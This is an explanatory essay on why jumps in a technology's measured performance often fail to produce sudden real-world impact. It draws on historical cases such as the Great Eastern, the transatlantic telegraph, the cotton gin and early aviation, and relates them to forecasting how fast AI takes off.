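# Jumps in technical performance and jumps in impact: why they often come apart

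## What is the difference between a jump in performance and a jump in impact?

People often confuse improvements in a technology with the changes its use causes in the world. Either can come slowly or suddenly, and the pace of the improvements is an unreliable guide to the pace of the wider changes. In December 1903 the Wright Flyer made the first controlled, powered flights by an aeroplane with a person aboard, but for decades afterwards most people and goods still travelled by ship, rail and road. In May and June 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, using tanks, radios and aircraft that engineers had improved step by step since the First World War.

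A performance metric is a measure of what a technology can do, such as an aircraft's speed, a bomb's explosive yield per kilogram or a program's error rate on a test. Impact is the change a technology causes outside the laboratory, in output, income, military results, health or research. A discontinuity is progress far above the earlier trend. People use the word for both performance and impact, often without saying which they mean.

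### Measuring a jump in years

A workable yardstick comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical case studies that a small research group assembled to judge whether artificial intelligence might advance abruptly. The group expresses a jump as the number of years that the old rate of progress would have needed to produce the same gain. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only 5 years have passed, so the machine came 95 years early. With *r* for the old yearly rate, the size of the discontinuity *D* is

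*D* = (new value − last value) / *r* − years elapsed = 200 / 2 − 5 = 95.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point clearly departs from it, so a point high above a sparse or noisy record does not qualify.

Because of the formula's last term, *D* is zero if a metric stands still for a century and then gains the whole 200 units in a day, since the gain only returns the metric to its old trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the formula also needs at least two earlier data points, because a single point gives no rate.

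For a forecaster, the useful test of a discontinuity in this sense is whether past data would have predicted the next point, not whether a mathematical function has a gap. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, an essay on the vocabulary of AI forecasting, illustrates the difference with two curves. The rounding function is discontinuous to a mathematician, but it climbs in identical steps, so anyone who has seen a few can predict the next. An S-shaped curve has no gaps but is notoriously hard to extrapolate before it bends.

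The result of that test depends on which curve is fitted to past progress. Suppose the quantity in the example had climbed from 500 to 600 over the previous fifty years. A straight line through those points rises by 2 units a year and gives a jump of 95 years. An exponential curve through the same points grows by about 0.37 per cent a year and gives a jump of about 74 years. The choice of curve matters far more for the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships (the best long record available), the ship came around 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and on that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

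The starting year of a trend can matter as much as its shape. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in land speed records when it fitted one straight line to the whole history, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it used several lines. The most striking change in the record is that the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, which a measure built to detect single jumps can easily miss.

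Time scale is another source of disagreement. In *Continuity assumptions*, Kulveit distinguishes a true step from a very steep slope and notes that the two look alike from a distance or at low resolution. A data series on book production with one point every fifty or a hundred years cannot show whether a change took a decade or a day, which may be what matters most to someone who has to respond to it.

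When the factory made its first Xootr scooter, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which the formula turns into infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside because every new product creates one. It argues that an important new product would also show up in some broader metric that people were already improving, such as the cost of getting across town. This convention is sensible for performance, but it needs care with impact, since the impact of any new technology starts at zero.

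### Value multiplied by use

A simple model connects the two quantities. Let *P* be the level of performance at some date, *v*(*P*) the value that a user gets from the technology at that level (compared with whatever the user would otherwise have done), and *s* the share of possible users who have taken it up. Then

impact per possible user = *v*(*P*) × *s*.

Multiplying by the number of possible users gives the total. This crude model treats all users alike and omits effects on people who never use the technology, which make up most of a weapon's impact. It is still enough to show how impact can jump while *P* changes smoothly.

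Suppose a firm delivers parcels by drone from a depot 50 km from every customer, so each delivery is a 100 km round trip. In the first year the best drone can fly 50 km, and engineers extend the range by 10 per cent a year. Each customer who switches from vans to drones gains $200 a year.

| Years from start | Range of best drone | Share of customers using drones | Yearly gain per possible customer |
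|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km | 0% | $0 |
| 3 | 67 km | 0% | $0 |
| 6 | 89 km | 0% | $0 |
| 7 | 97 km | 0% | $0 |
| 8 | 107 km | 100% | $200 |

The drone's range passes 100 km after about 7.3 years. Range improves by 10 per cent that year, as it does every year, so there is no discontinuity in range. But use jumps from no customers to all of them, because every customer has the same threshold, meaning the level of performance, price or reliability at which a given user finds a technology worth using. If customers lived at different distances, the share using the drone would climb gradually.

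The jump in use doesn't show how large the impact is. If drones saved each customer $2 a year instead of $200, the adoption column would be the same, but hardly anyone would notice the change. The number of drone deliveries jumps from zero, but the broader metric, the cost of getting a parcel to the customer, which vans had been lowering for years, might barely move.

Value can also change while performance stays the same. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change. He argued that the critical event is usually the application of an existing technology to a new domain, which he compared to the birth of a species. In the model, *P* is constant and *v* changes because the users are new.

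### The four combinations

A smooth or sharp metric can go with a smooth or sharp impact, which makes four combinations.

| Performance metric | Impact | In the model | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | Value and use both change gradually | Penicillin against syphilis |
| Smooth | Sharp | Performance crosses a threshold on which a great deal hangs | The fall of France, 1940 |
| Sharp | Smooth or flat | The property that leaps adds little value, or few people can use it | The *Great Eastern* |
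| Sharp | Sharp | The leap clears a threshold and users already have everything else they need | The transatlantic telegraph, 1866 |

Given its reputation, penicillin is a surprising entry for the first row. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time the drug arrived, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years between 1916 and 2015. Grace notes that the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. The previous drug already worked, and penicillin seems to have been little more effective in patients who took it. Its main advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take. AI Impacts looked only briefly at the effectiveness of treatment, so the claim that it improved smoothly is weaker than the claim about deaths.

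The French defeat in the second row depended on much besides equipment, and nobody has a clean metric for it. The best-measured example of the threshold mechanism comes from aviation. Aircraft gained speed and range year by year, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because an aeroplane could not compete until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Alcock and Brown did so that year in a modified bomber, crossing at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts measures that as a 351-year jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Grace calculates that if the Wright Flyer had had the range in 1903, its speed of about 30 miles per hour would have been only six years ahead of the ships.

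The 1919 flight shows how a threshold can turn a smooth trend in range into a jump in crossing speed. But crossing speed is still a performance metric, and the flight had no sudden impact. It took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland, and *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) lists it among the many firsts that had little or no practical value.

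The *Great Eastern* was far larger than earlier ships, but shipping turned out not to need a ship that large. Her owners never filled the cargo holds and ran her at a loss for years. After she struck a rock, her hull was too big for the usual repair docks. Grace found that, on many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Her one notable success came when a later owner used her to lay the second working telegraph cable across the Atlantic, a job she was not designed for. This fits Levinthal's point about new domains well, although Grace doubts that the job strictly needed so large a ship.

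That cable is the example for the last row. Before the telegraph, news crossed the ocean by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried messages in 1858 but failed within about a month. AI Impacts estimates that it was a jump of 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a 140-character message, compared with 1,335 years for its successor. But it was so slow that a ship would have delivered any text longer than about 1,400 words sooner. The cable of 1866 kept working. The first telegrams followed less than a day after the cable ship reached port, and both continents already had telegraph lines on land and merchants who wanted news.

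In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) used newspaper records of cotton prices and shipments to study the effects of the transatlantic telegraph. The average gap between cotton prices on the two sides of the ocean fell and became less volatile, while trade grew and fluctuated more, because exporters could now respond to current demand abroad. In *How information frictions affect trade and price patterns*, Steinwender estimates the gain at around 8 per cent of the annual value of trade. The fall in the price gap was measured directly from the records, but the 8 per cent estimate also depends on a model of how exporters form expectations. Both results cover only cotton.

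In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson also distinguishes a capability takeoff from an impact takeoff. A takeoff here is the transition from AI with significant effects to AI that transforms the world. He argues that either kind could be faster than the other. Regulation and other bottlenecks could spread the effects of a sudden gain in ability over a longer time, while shorter adoption delays for more advanced systems could make the effects arrive faster.

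### Three kinds of metric

How closely a metric tracks impact depends partly on what it measures, and AI Impacts sorted its metrics accordingly. A feature, such as ship size or light intensity, is one desirable property that falls well short of capturing the activity's purpose. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean of seeds in a day, roughly captures that purpose. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, approximates the value of the whole activity, taking its costs into account.

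Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, often credited with transforming the American South, shows that whether a technology produced a jump can depend on the metric. AI Impacts estimates a jump of 10 to 25 years in cotton cleaned per person per day, a performance proxy, though from rather doubtful data. The group could not establish a clear jump in cost per value of cotton cleaned, a value proxy. American cotton production, which is closer to impact, followed the same steep path before and after the gin, according to Grace.

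AI Impacts counted 73 discontinuities of ten years or more in 16 trends that tracked features of products, but only 2 in the 6 trends that tracked how well products performed overall. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and many of the 73 are jumps only relative to an unclear past trend. There were too few value proxies for a useful comparison. Still, a gap this large fits the lesson of the *Great Eastern*, that a rich enthusiast can push one property far beyond the trend if he is willing to sacrifice the others.

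In theory, value should also move more smoothly than features, because makers will spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold early. In AI Impacts' example, guns that fire at just over 500 metres per second are a hundred times more useful than guns just under that speed, and current guns manage 100. Makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Speed would jump, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so the value net of cost would hardly jump. Similarly, a drone maker in year four, with a range of 73 km, could fit expensive batteries, reach 100 km early and sell first to the customers with the most to gain. Net benefit would then rise gradually from an earlier date, even though range had jumped.

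The argument requires makers to foresee the threshold and be able to reach it by spending more. AI Impacts says it does not know how well the evidence supports the theory, and offers one supporting case. In energy released per weight of explosive, the first atomic bombs were a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at previous rates, but they brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The cost estimates in that comparison are very uncertain, and explosive power per dollar does not measure what a government gains from being able to destroy a city with a single aircraft.

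## Which record-breaking jumps changed little, and which changed much?

Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found were in trends that tracked a single feature of a product. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Share with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products (ship size, firing rate of guns) | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
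| Technical features (light intensity) | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Performance of products (cotton cleaned per person per day) | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Because of how the researchers chose their trends, these figures are at best an upper limit for technology in general. Their method may also have favoured product features, because they began with a suspected jump and then looked for a related metric. Starting from an unusually large ship, for example, would lead them to measure ship size. Two trends in British warship size supplied 17 of the 73 jumps in the first row, and none of the 17 counts as a jump if warship size was growing hyperbolically. Without them, the average for product features would still be 3.5, about five times the figure for the other trends.

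A single property is easier to improve because a designer can let the others get worse. Suppose a machine's worth is the product of five properties. If an engineer improves one fivefold and lets the other four fall by a third each, the new machine is worth 5 × (2/3)⁴ = 0.99 times as much as the old one. The buyer gains nothing from a record fivefold jump. Technical features probably jump less often than product features because no one can make this kind of trade for them. A physicist can't choose the temperature at which a material stops superconducting the way a shipbuilder can choose the length of a ship.

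### Three records with few users

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. The passengers for the Far East never came, and her owners put her on the Atlantic instead. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, her first American voyage took in $120,000, compared with the $700,000 the company had expected, and cost $72,000 to run. The remaining $48,000 covered less than ten days of the company's interest payments, which were $5,000 a day.

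The *Great Eastern*'s lead of some 400 years was over warships. For the length of civilian ships, Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* found a jump of about 40 years. Brunel's own liners had grown faster still. *The Evolution of Size*, an enthusiasts' comparison chart from The Great Ocean Liners, lists his *Great Western* of 1838 at 1,340 gross tons and his *Great Britain* of 1845 at 3,270. At that rate, nearly 14 per cent a year, his ships would have reached the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915 tons in about 1859. Two ships are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that Brunel kept building larger ships at his own pace after demand had stopped keeping up. No ship could carry more passengers than the *Great Eastern* until 1913.

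The German army's Paris Gun, which shelled the city from about 75 miles away in 1918, more deliberately sacrificed everything else for range. According to Porter's *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), the arms maker Krupp proposed it in late 1916 as a 21 cm gun that would throw a 100 kg shell 100 km. The army wanted it ready for production within 14 months. The shell had to leave the muzzle at 1,500 metres per second, which required an exceptionally long barrel, and Krupp saved time by starting from surplus naval guns. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) puts the shell's height at 42,300 metres, a jump of 227 years.

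The shell's altitude was a by-product of the gun's range. In a vacuum, a shell fired at 45 degrees peaks at a quarter of its range, so a range of 75 miles implies a height of about 19 miles. In air, aiming higher than 45 degrees can extend the range, because thin air slows a shell less. The height is an estimate, since Germany never handed over a complete gun, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to. But observers saw where the shells landed and roughly where the gun stood, so there is little doubt about the range.

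The army sacrificed usefulness for that range. Each shell carried a small payload, the barrels needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Its only use was to frighten the people of Paris. It did not change the course of the war, which Germany lost that November.

The third case, superconductivity, involved no such trade-off. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) to just under 30, which seemed to be the limit under the accepted theory. In 1986 a copper-oxide ceramic reached 35 K, and a year later a related compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. AI Impacts, in *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*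 (2020), measures that second step as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K.

The new critical temperature was above 77 K, so the material could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. But a usable wire needs more than a high critical temperature, and YBa2Cu3O7 did poorly on several of the other requirements.

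YBa2Cu3O7 is brittle, like other ceramics. Manufacturers can draw a metal alloy into long, thin filaments and wind them into a coil, but a ceramic cracks. Like every superconductor, YBa2Cu3O7 also has a critical current, above which resistance returns. This limit depends on how well its crystal grains line up. Where neighbouring grains are tilted by more than a few degrees, much less current can cross the boundary. Packing the powder into a tube, a cheap way to make wire from some other brittle superconductors, therefore gives a poor conductor. A strong magnetic field lowers the critical current further, especially near 77 K.

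Manufacturers solved this by growing a layer of superconductor about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a flexible metal tape, with thin layers in between to keep the crystals aligned. The superconductor makes up only a small part of the tape, and the process is slow and exacting because one bad spot can limit the current along the whole length. This makes the tape expensive, and most hospital MRI scanners still use niobium-titanium wire, which has to be kept colder but is much easier to make.

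Fusion reactors have created new demand for the material, because a stronger magnetic field lets a smaller machine confine the hot fuel. In September 2021 MIT and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a large magnet at 20 tesla, using tape from the same chemical family. Such magnets run at around 20 K, far below the 1987 record of 93 K, because the tape carries much more current in a strong field when it is that cold. Reactor designers will pay for this ability, which the record did not measure. Manufacturing is still a research problem. In *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7*, Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026) describe renewed interest in copper-oxide superconductors for the next generation of magnets, but warn that defects can weaken or even destroy the superconductivity. They use computer simulation to study how moving atoms change the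 crystal's structure.

### Two Atlantic cables

The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 come close to a controlled comparison because they did the same job. The 1858 cable, which soon failed, was the larger jump only because AI Impacts measured the speed of a short message, not price, capacity or how long the cable lasted.

By those standards the first cable performed very badly. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signal was so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat parts of messages. One engineer raised the voltage, which ruined the insulation after only 400 messages. Steinwender says the connection lasted three weeks and was too slow for commerce, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* says it lasted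 six weeks. Some newspapers later wondered whether the cable had been a hoax.

The cable of 1866 carried about 8 words a minute, nearly eighty times the rate of the Queen's message. Pingdom's *Transatlantic cable handled 8 words a minute in 1866*, a company blog post, gives the first price as $10 a word with a minimum of ten words. Few private people could have afforded that, but a cotton price fits into a few words. Merchants could read the Reuter's Telegram, a digest of news and prices, for free in the cotton exchanges' newsrooms, so one message could inform a whole market.

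Steinwender's study shows how quickly it did so. Her records, from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*, cover all 604 working days from a year before the cable opened to a year after. Both exchanges graded cotton in the same way, so she could compare the price of one grade in the two cities. The newspapers also printed the date foreign news was sent, which let her work out how old the latest known price was on any given day.

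| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest Liverpool price known in New York | 10.0 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Gap between Liverpool and New York prices | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Variance of that gap | 3.36 | 0.25 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

After the cable opened, the average gap between New York and Liverpool prices fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. Shipments rose by 37 per cent and their variance more than doubled. Before the cable, New York learned of Liverpool's prices by steamer. Liverpool prices began a two-day jump of 12 per cent on 30 September 1865, but the next steamer to reach New York, on 2 October, brought prices from 23 September. News of the jump arrived only on 9 October, and New York's price and exports then rose at once.

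A simple comparison of the two years could mislead, because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the first one began. Steinwender subtracted transport costs and allowed for the supply of cotton reaching New York, and the drop in the price gap barely changed. She also used variation in how long news took to arrive, caused by the weather's effect on steamer speeds and by cable breakdowns. Each extra day of delay was associated with about 23 per cent more variance in the price gap. This figure falls to about 15 per cent, with a standard error of 9, when she separates the daily delays from the opening of the cable, so this evidence is weaker than the before-and-after comparison.

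Her most convincing check tests whether New York prices followed the latest Liverpool price that merchants could know. Before the cable, New York prices moved with the Liverpool price brought by the last steamer and did not respond to the previous day's price, which nobody in New York had seen. Afterwards, they followed the telegraphed price, and the price a steamer would have brought no longer mattered. The same test on exports gives a clear result only for the first year, because the later estimates are too noisy.

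Steinwender estimates an 8 per cent gain, about three quarters of it from sending cotton at better times and the rest from sending more of it. Other effects took longer. Merchants began to trade transatlantic cotton futures, contracts for later delivery, in 1868 or 1869, and the exchanges organised that trade only in the 1870s.

### A famous machine without a clear break

Unlike the *Great Eastern*, Eli Whitney's cotton gin has a reputation for having changed much. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* gives the usual account, in which American cotton exports grew from under 150,000 pounds a year before the gin to over 18 million by the end of the century. Production grew from two million pounds to more than sixty million within about a decade. But rapid growth after 1793 is evidence of a break in the trend only if growth was slower before.

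In *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, AI Impacts doubts that the gin caused a sudden change in the growth of cotton production. Its production data start in 1790, only three years before the gin, so it used export figures to look further back. The early exports seem to lie on the same steep curve as the later production, if one ignores an unusually low figure for 1790. This evidence is thin, but the evidence for the popular account of a sudden change is no better.

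Planters' choices suggest that the new gin was a mixed improvement. Most plantations had one within five years, but some planters still used the older foot-powered gins in the mid-1860s. Whitney's machine tore the cotton from its seeds with wire teeth, which damaged the long, clean fibre that textile makers wanted. The older gins pinched the fibre off between rollers and kept it whole. The new gin's great advantage was that it could clean short-staple cotton, which grew inland, where the finer long-staple kind did not. Angela Lakwete, the historian whose book AI Impacts relied on most, argues that the gin's history was continuous, with makers of both types competing for decades.

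A smooth production curve doesn't prove that the gin had little impact. If the older machines could not have handled the growing crop of short-staple cotton, growth might have stalled without Whitney's gin, and its effect would be the difference between actual production and that lower level. This matters beyond the cotton trade because the boom drove the expansion of slavery and the seizure of Indigenous land across the South. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that historians routinely credit the gin with starting these changes, but that very few have seriously studied the machine itself. We still need evidence of how much short-staple cotton the older gins could have cleaned, and at what cost.

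## Why did powered flight take decades to matter after 1903?

The Wright brothers' Flyer, which people who argue about the pace of AI often cite as a sudden leap, flew in 1903, but the aeroplane still had almost no customers five years later. By contrast, most American cotton plantations had one of Whitney's gins within five years of its invention. Each group of potential aircraft users was waiting for a different property to improve. Armies began to use aircraft in large numbers 11 years after the first flight, airlines had one that could cover its costs from passenger fares after about 33 years, and aircraft carried more passengers across the Atlantic than ships did after about 55.

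### Fifty-nine seconds

Orville Wright flew 120 feet in 12 seconds in North Carolina on 17 December 1903. The brothers made three more flights that day, and Wilbur's last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. According to the National Park Service's *1903-The First Flight*, Orville moved over the ground at only 6.8 mph, but a 27 mph headwind brought his airspeed to 34 mph. His telegram home, quoted by Wright State University Libraries (2017), gave an average airspeed of 31 mph for the day. After the fourth flight, a gust rolled the airplane over, and it never flew again.

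Sustained flight has a sharp threshold because the wings must produce enough lift to at least equal the machine's weight, and lift grows with the square of airspeed. At the same wing angle, a machine that reaches 80 per cent of the speed it needs gets only 64 per cent of the lift it needs, so it stays on the ground. Engineers could therefore improve engines, wings and propellers for years without achieving sustained flight.

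Control mattered as much as lift. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian, funded by the War Department, had a more powerful engine than the Wrights. But he relied on power to keep a supposedly stable machine in the air, and its passenger could do little to steer it. The Wrights made over a thousand glides before they fitted an engine. The National Park Service describes their machine as the first controllable, heavier-than-air machine to take off from level ground under its own power and land at the same height. That made flight possible, but Wilbur's 852-foot flight was too short to be useful for travel, since a person could walk that far in about three minutes.

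### From a field in Ohio to the Western Front

| Year | Aircraft | Load | Speed | Distance or endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | Pilot | 31 mph | 852 feet |
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | Pilot | 37 mph | 24 miles |
| 1909 | Wright Military Flyer | Pilot and passenger | 42 mph | 73 minutes |
| 1914 | BE2c (British) | Two crew | 72 mph | Over 3 hours |
| 1920s | Fokker Trimotor | 8–12 passengers | 106 mph | 680 miles |
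| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 21–28 passengers | 193 mph | 1,500 miles |

From the Flyer to the DC-3, aircraft speed rose about sixfold, while range rose several thousandfold. Speed records therefore reflected only a small part of what made aircraft useful.

The first big gain in distance came from better control. Rumerman reports in *1905 – The First Practical Airplane* that the first eight flights of the Flyer III each lasted less than 20 seconds and ended in damage. In July 1905 a crash threw Orville out through the top wing. The brothers then nearly doubled the area of the elevator, the surface that makes the aircraft climb or dive, and moved it much further in front of the wings. On 5 October Wilbur flew 30 circuits of a field near Dayton, covering 24 miles in 39.5 minutes, and landed only when he ran out of fuel.

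At first, the Wright brothers could not find a buyer for their aircraft. The US War Department turned them down, and Britain would not pay before seeing the machine fly. The French doubted that American newspapers could have missed such flights, and thought the $200,000 price was too high. The Wrights feared that rivals would copy their design, so they refused to show the aircraft until a buyer had agreed to a price. They took it apart in November 1905 and did not fly again for nearly three years.

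When the US Army did ask for an aeroplane, in December 1907, it specified what a military user needed. According to the Army's summary, the machine had to carry two people, stay up for an hour, hold fuel for 125 miles and average 40 mph. It also had to be simple enough for an intelligent person to learn to fly in a reasonable time.

Safety was the weak point of early aeroplanes. Bradsher (2019), in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, recounts that during the trials of September 1908 a propeller cracked and fouled a rudder wire, and the crash killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Orville Wright returned in July 1909 and flew for an hour and 12 minutes with a passenger, but he still needed a rail and a ton of falling weights to take off.

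The contract price was $25,000, plus $2,500 for each mile per hour above 40. The Army paid $30,000, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer*, which implies a bonus for two extra miles per hour. The aeroplane was the Army's only one for nearly two years, and was retired by March 1911 after several crashes and repairs.

European armies bought more aircraft. When war broke out in August 1914, Germany had 180, France 136 and Britain 48, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *World War I Begins*. The historian David Edgerton, quoted by the history blog Airminded (2010), gives different counts of 232, 120 and 113.

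Reconnaissance was the first job that aircraft did well, because a scout only had to carry an observer and a few hours' fuel and return safely. The BE2c could do this, and *The War in the Air*, an online history, calls it typical of British aircraft in 1914. 1914-1918-online's *Air Warfare* (2018) describes how airmen reported troop movements at Mons and the Marne, and later photographed enemy positions and corrected artillery fire. The British air arm grew from 1,244 people to 291,748.

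Bombing needed heavier payloads and much better accuracy. British commanders noted in late 1915 that their bombing was not doing the damage they wanted. The British dropped 13,000 bombs in the first four days of the Somme, and German analysts later questioned how much some of that bombing had achieved. The historian John Morrow concludes that military aviation did not decide the First World War, although it proved its worth in supporting armies on the battlefield.

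The war also hid the poor durability of aircraft. France built 68,000 aircraft and lost 52,000 of them in battle, so it mattered little to the army whether an engine or airframe would have lasted for years, but airlines needed aircraft that did. Military demand also fell after the war. Britain had about 3,300 first-line aircraft in 1918 and 850 in 1934, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1934).

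### Letters before passengers

The First World War left thousands of surplus aircraft and unemployed pilots, but early airlines still lacked aircraft that passengers would pay enough to use. KLM began in 1919 and Qantas in 1920, and the magazine Airways describes flying in that period as noisy, cold and expensive. Aircraft landed often to refuel, and they flew low, through rough air, because their cabins were not pressurised. Passengers were so often airsick that many airlines hired nurses.

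Mail suited these aircraft better than passengers did. A passenger with luggage weighs about as much as 6,000 half-ounce letters, and letters need no seat or heating. A regular US air mail service began in May 1918 with Army pilots. In August the Post Office took over with its own pilots, more than thirty of whom died over the next decade. Aircraft were faster than trains but had little advantage over them, because trains ran all night and aircraft could not. In the 1920s the Post Office built lines of lighted beacons so that pilots could fly in the dark.

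From 1925, American law let the Post Office hire private airlines to carry mail, and most of them depended more on mail payments than on fares. European governments subsidized their airlines directly. When Britain created Imperial Airways in 1924, it promised the company £1 million over ten years. In 1930 Congress began to pay American carriers for the space they offered rather than the weight of mail they carried, which rewarded them for buying larger aircraft with room for passengers.

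To live on fares, an airline needs a low enough cost per seat. If an aircraft costs *C* to run for an hour, flies at speed *v* and has *n* seats, of which a share *f* are full, then

cost of carrying one passenger one mile = *C* / (*v* × *n* × *f*).

Bowen and Rodrigue, both transport geographers, give the speeds and distances of the last two aircraft in the table. At its top speed, a 12-seat Fokker Trimotor produced about 1,270 seat-miles an hour, while a DC-3 in its early 21-seat layout produced about 4,050. The DC-3 could therefore cost three times as much per hour to run without costing more per seat-mile. Longer engine life also lowered *C*. Engines of 1918 typically needed an overhaul after tens of hours, while those of the mid-1930s ran for hundreds.

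The DC-3 first flew on 17 December 1935, 32 years to the day after the Flyer, and entered service in 1936. C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, called it the first aircraft that could make money just by carrying passengers. He was not neutral, since he had urged Douglas to build it, and US airlines kept collecting mail payments for years. But the plane's seating capacity and speed support his main point. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026), air travel took over two decades to become mainstream even after passenger services began.

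### The width of the Atlantic

The threshold in range that Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919 amounts to a simple rule for the Atlantic record:

record speed = the faster of (best ship, best aircraft with a range of at least 1,600 miles).

Aircraft speed did not foreshadow the jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the airspeed record rose by about 16 mph a year, with no jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956. By Grace's comparison, the 1903 Flyer was about as fast as the liner that held the record in 1909. By 1914 a BE2c was more than twice as fast as that liner, but it would have covered little more than 200 miles in three hours at 72 mph.

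Aircraft gained the range to cross the ocean five years later, and by then their speed advantage over liners had grown much larger. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots (122 mph), about four times the liner's speed. If a BE2c could have crossed in 1914, it would have been only about 2.4 times as fast as the liner. Much of the 351-year jump therefore reflects how long range had lagged behind speed. The Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 followed the same pattern. Any ballistic missile that can reach across an ocean must travel at thousands of knots, so the R-7 produced a jump of about 500 years, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*.

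The 1919 transatlantic flight did not make a passenger service possible. Fuel for 1,600 miles took up most of what the converted bomber could lift, leaving room for two men and a small bag of mail. An airline needed to carry more over that distance, safely and at an affordable price. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, services by propeller aircraft and flying boats began only in the mid-1930s. The pressurised Constellation made regular crossings possible from 1945, in about 11 hours with stops in Newfoundland and Ireland.

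Aircraft beat ocean liners' speed in 1919 but took almost forty more years to win most of their passengers. Pan American's first Boeing 707 service, in October 1958, flew from New York to Paris in 8 hours and 41 minutes. AirlineRatings' *How The Jet Airliner Eclipsed Ocean Liners* says that jets affected passenger shipping almost immediately. Jets were only part of the reason ships lost passengers, since propeller aircraft were already carrying roughly as many people as ships.

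### Patents and neglect

Some of the delay could be blamed on the Wrights rather than on the airplane itself. They hid their machine and then sued their rivals, and few other people were working on the problem at first. This explanation has some force for the years before 1908. Crouch (2015), a historian of aviation, notes in his review article *Blaming Wilbur and Orville* that many people discounted the brothers' claims until their public flights in the summer of 1908. If they had flown openly from 1905, serious investment elsewhere might have begun about three years earlier.

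Neglect is a poor explanation for the delay after 1908. himaginary (2015), a Japanese economics blogger, quotes an official US estimate from Crouch's article that other countries spent $93.6 million on aviation between 1908 and 1913. That was enough to buy about 3,100 aeroplanes at the price the US Army paid for its Flyer, although some of the money surely went on airships.

The effect of the patents is more disputed. The Wrights sued the American manufacturer Glenn Curtiss in 1909 and won an injunction in January 1910. According to the ABA Journal, the courts lifted it a few months later. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents kept no manufacturer out of the market, which government orders dominated. In a 2014 post on Oxford University Press's blog, they also say that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped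 Curtiss from building aircraft after winning their case.

An article in Time calls the effect on American aviation "indisputably negative", arguing that litigation distracted the Wrights from research and left their aircraft obsolete by 1915. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), a post on an advocacy site, also disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims. But Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist (2015), sees little solid evidence that the lawsuits did serious harm and puts more weight on military need and money.

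This helps explain why America fell behind Europe, but much less why flying mattered so little to civilians everywhere. A German judge ruled against the Wrights, and their French opponents kept them in court long enough to avoid paying much. European factories then built tens of thousands of aircraft, yet Europe's airlines still needed subsidies in the 1920s.

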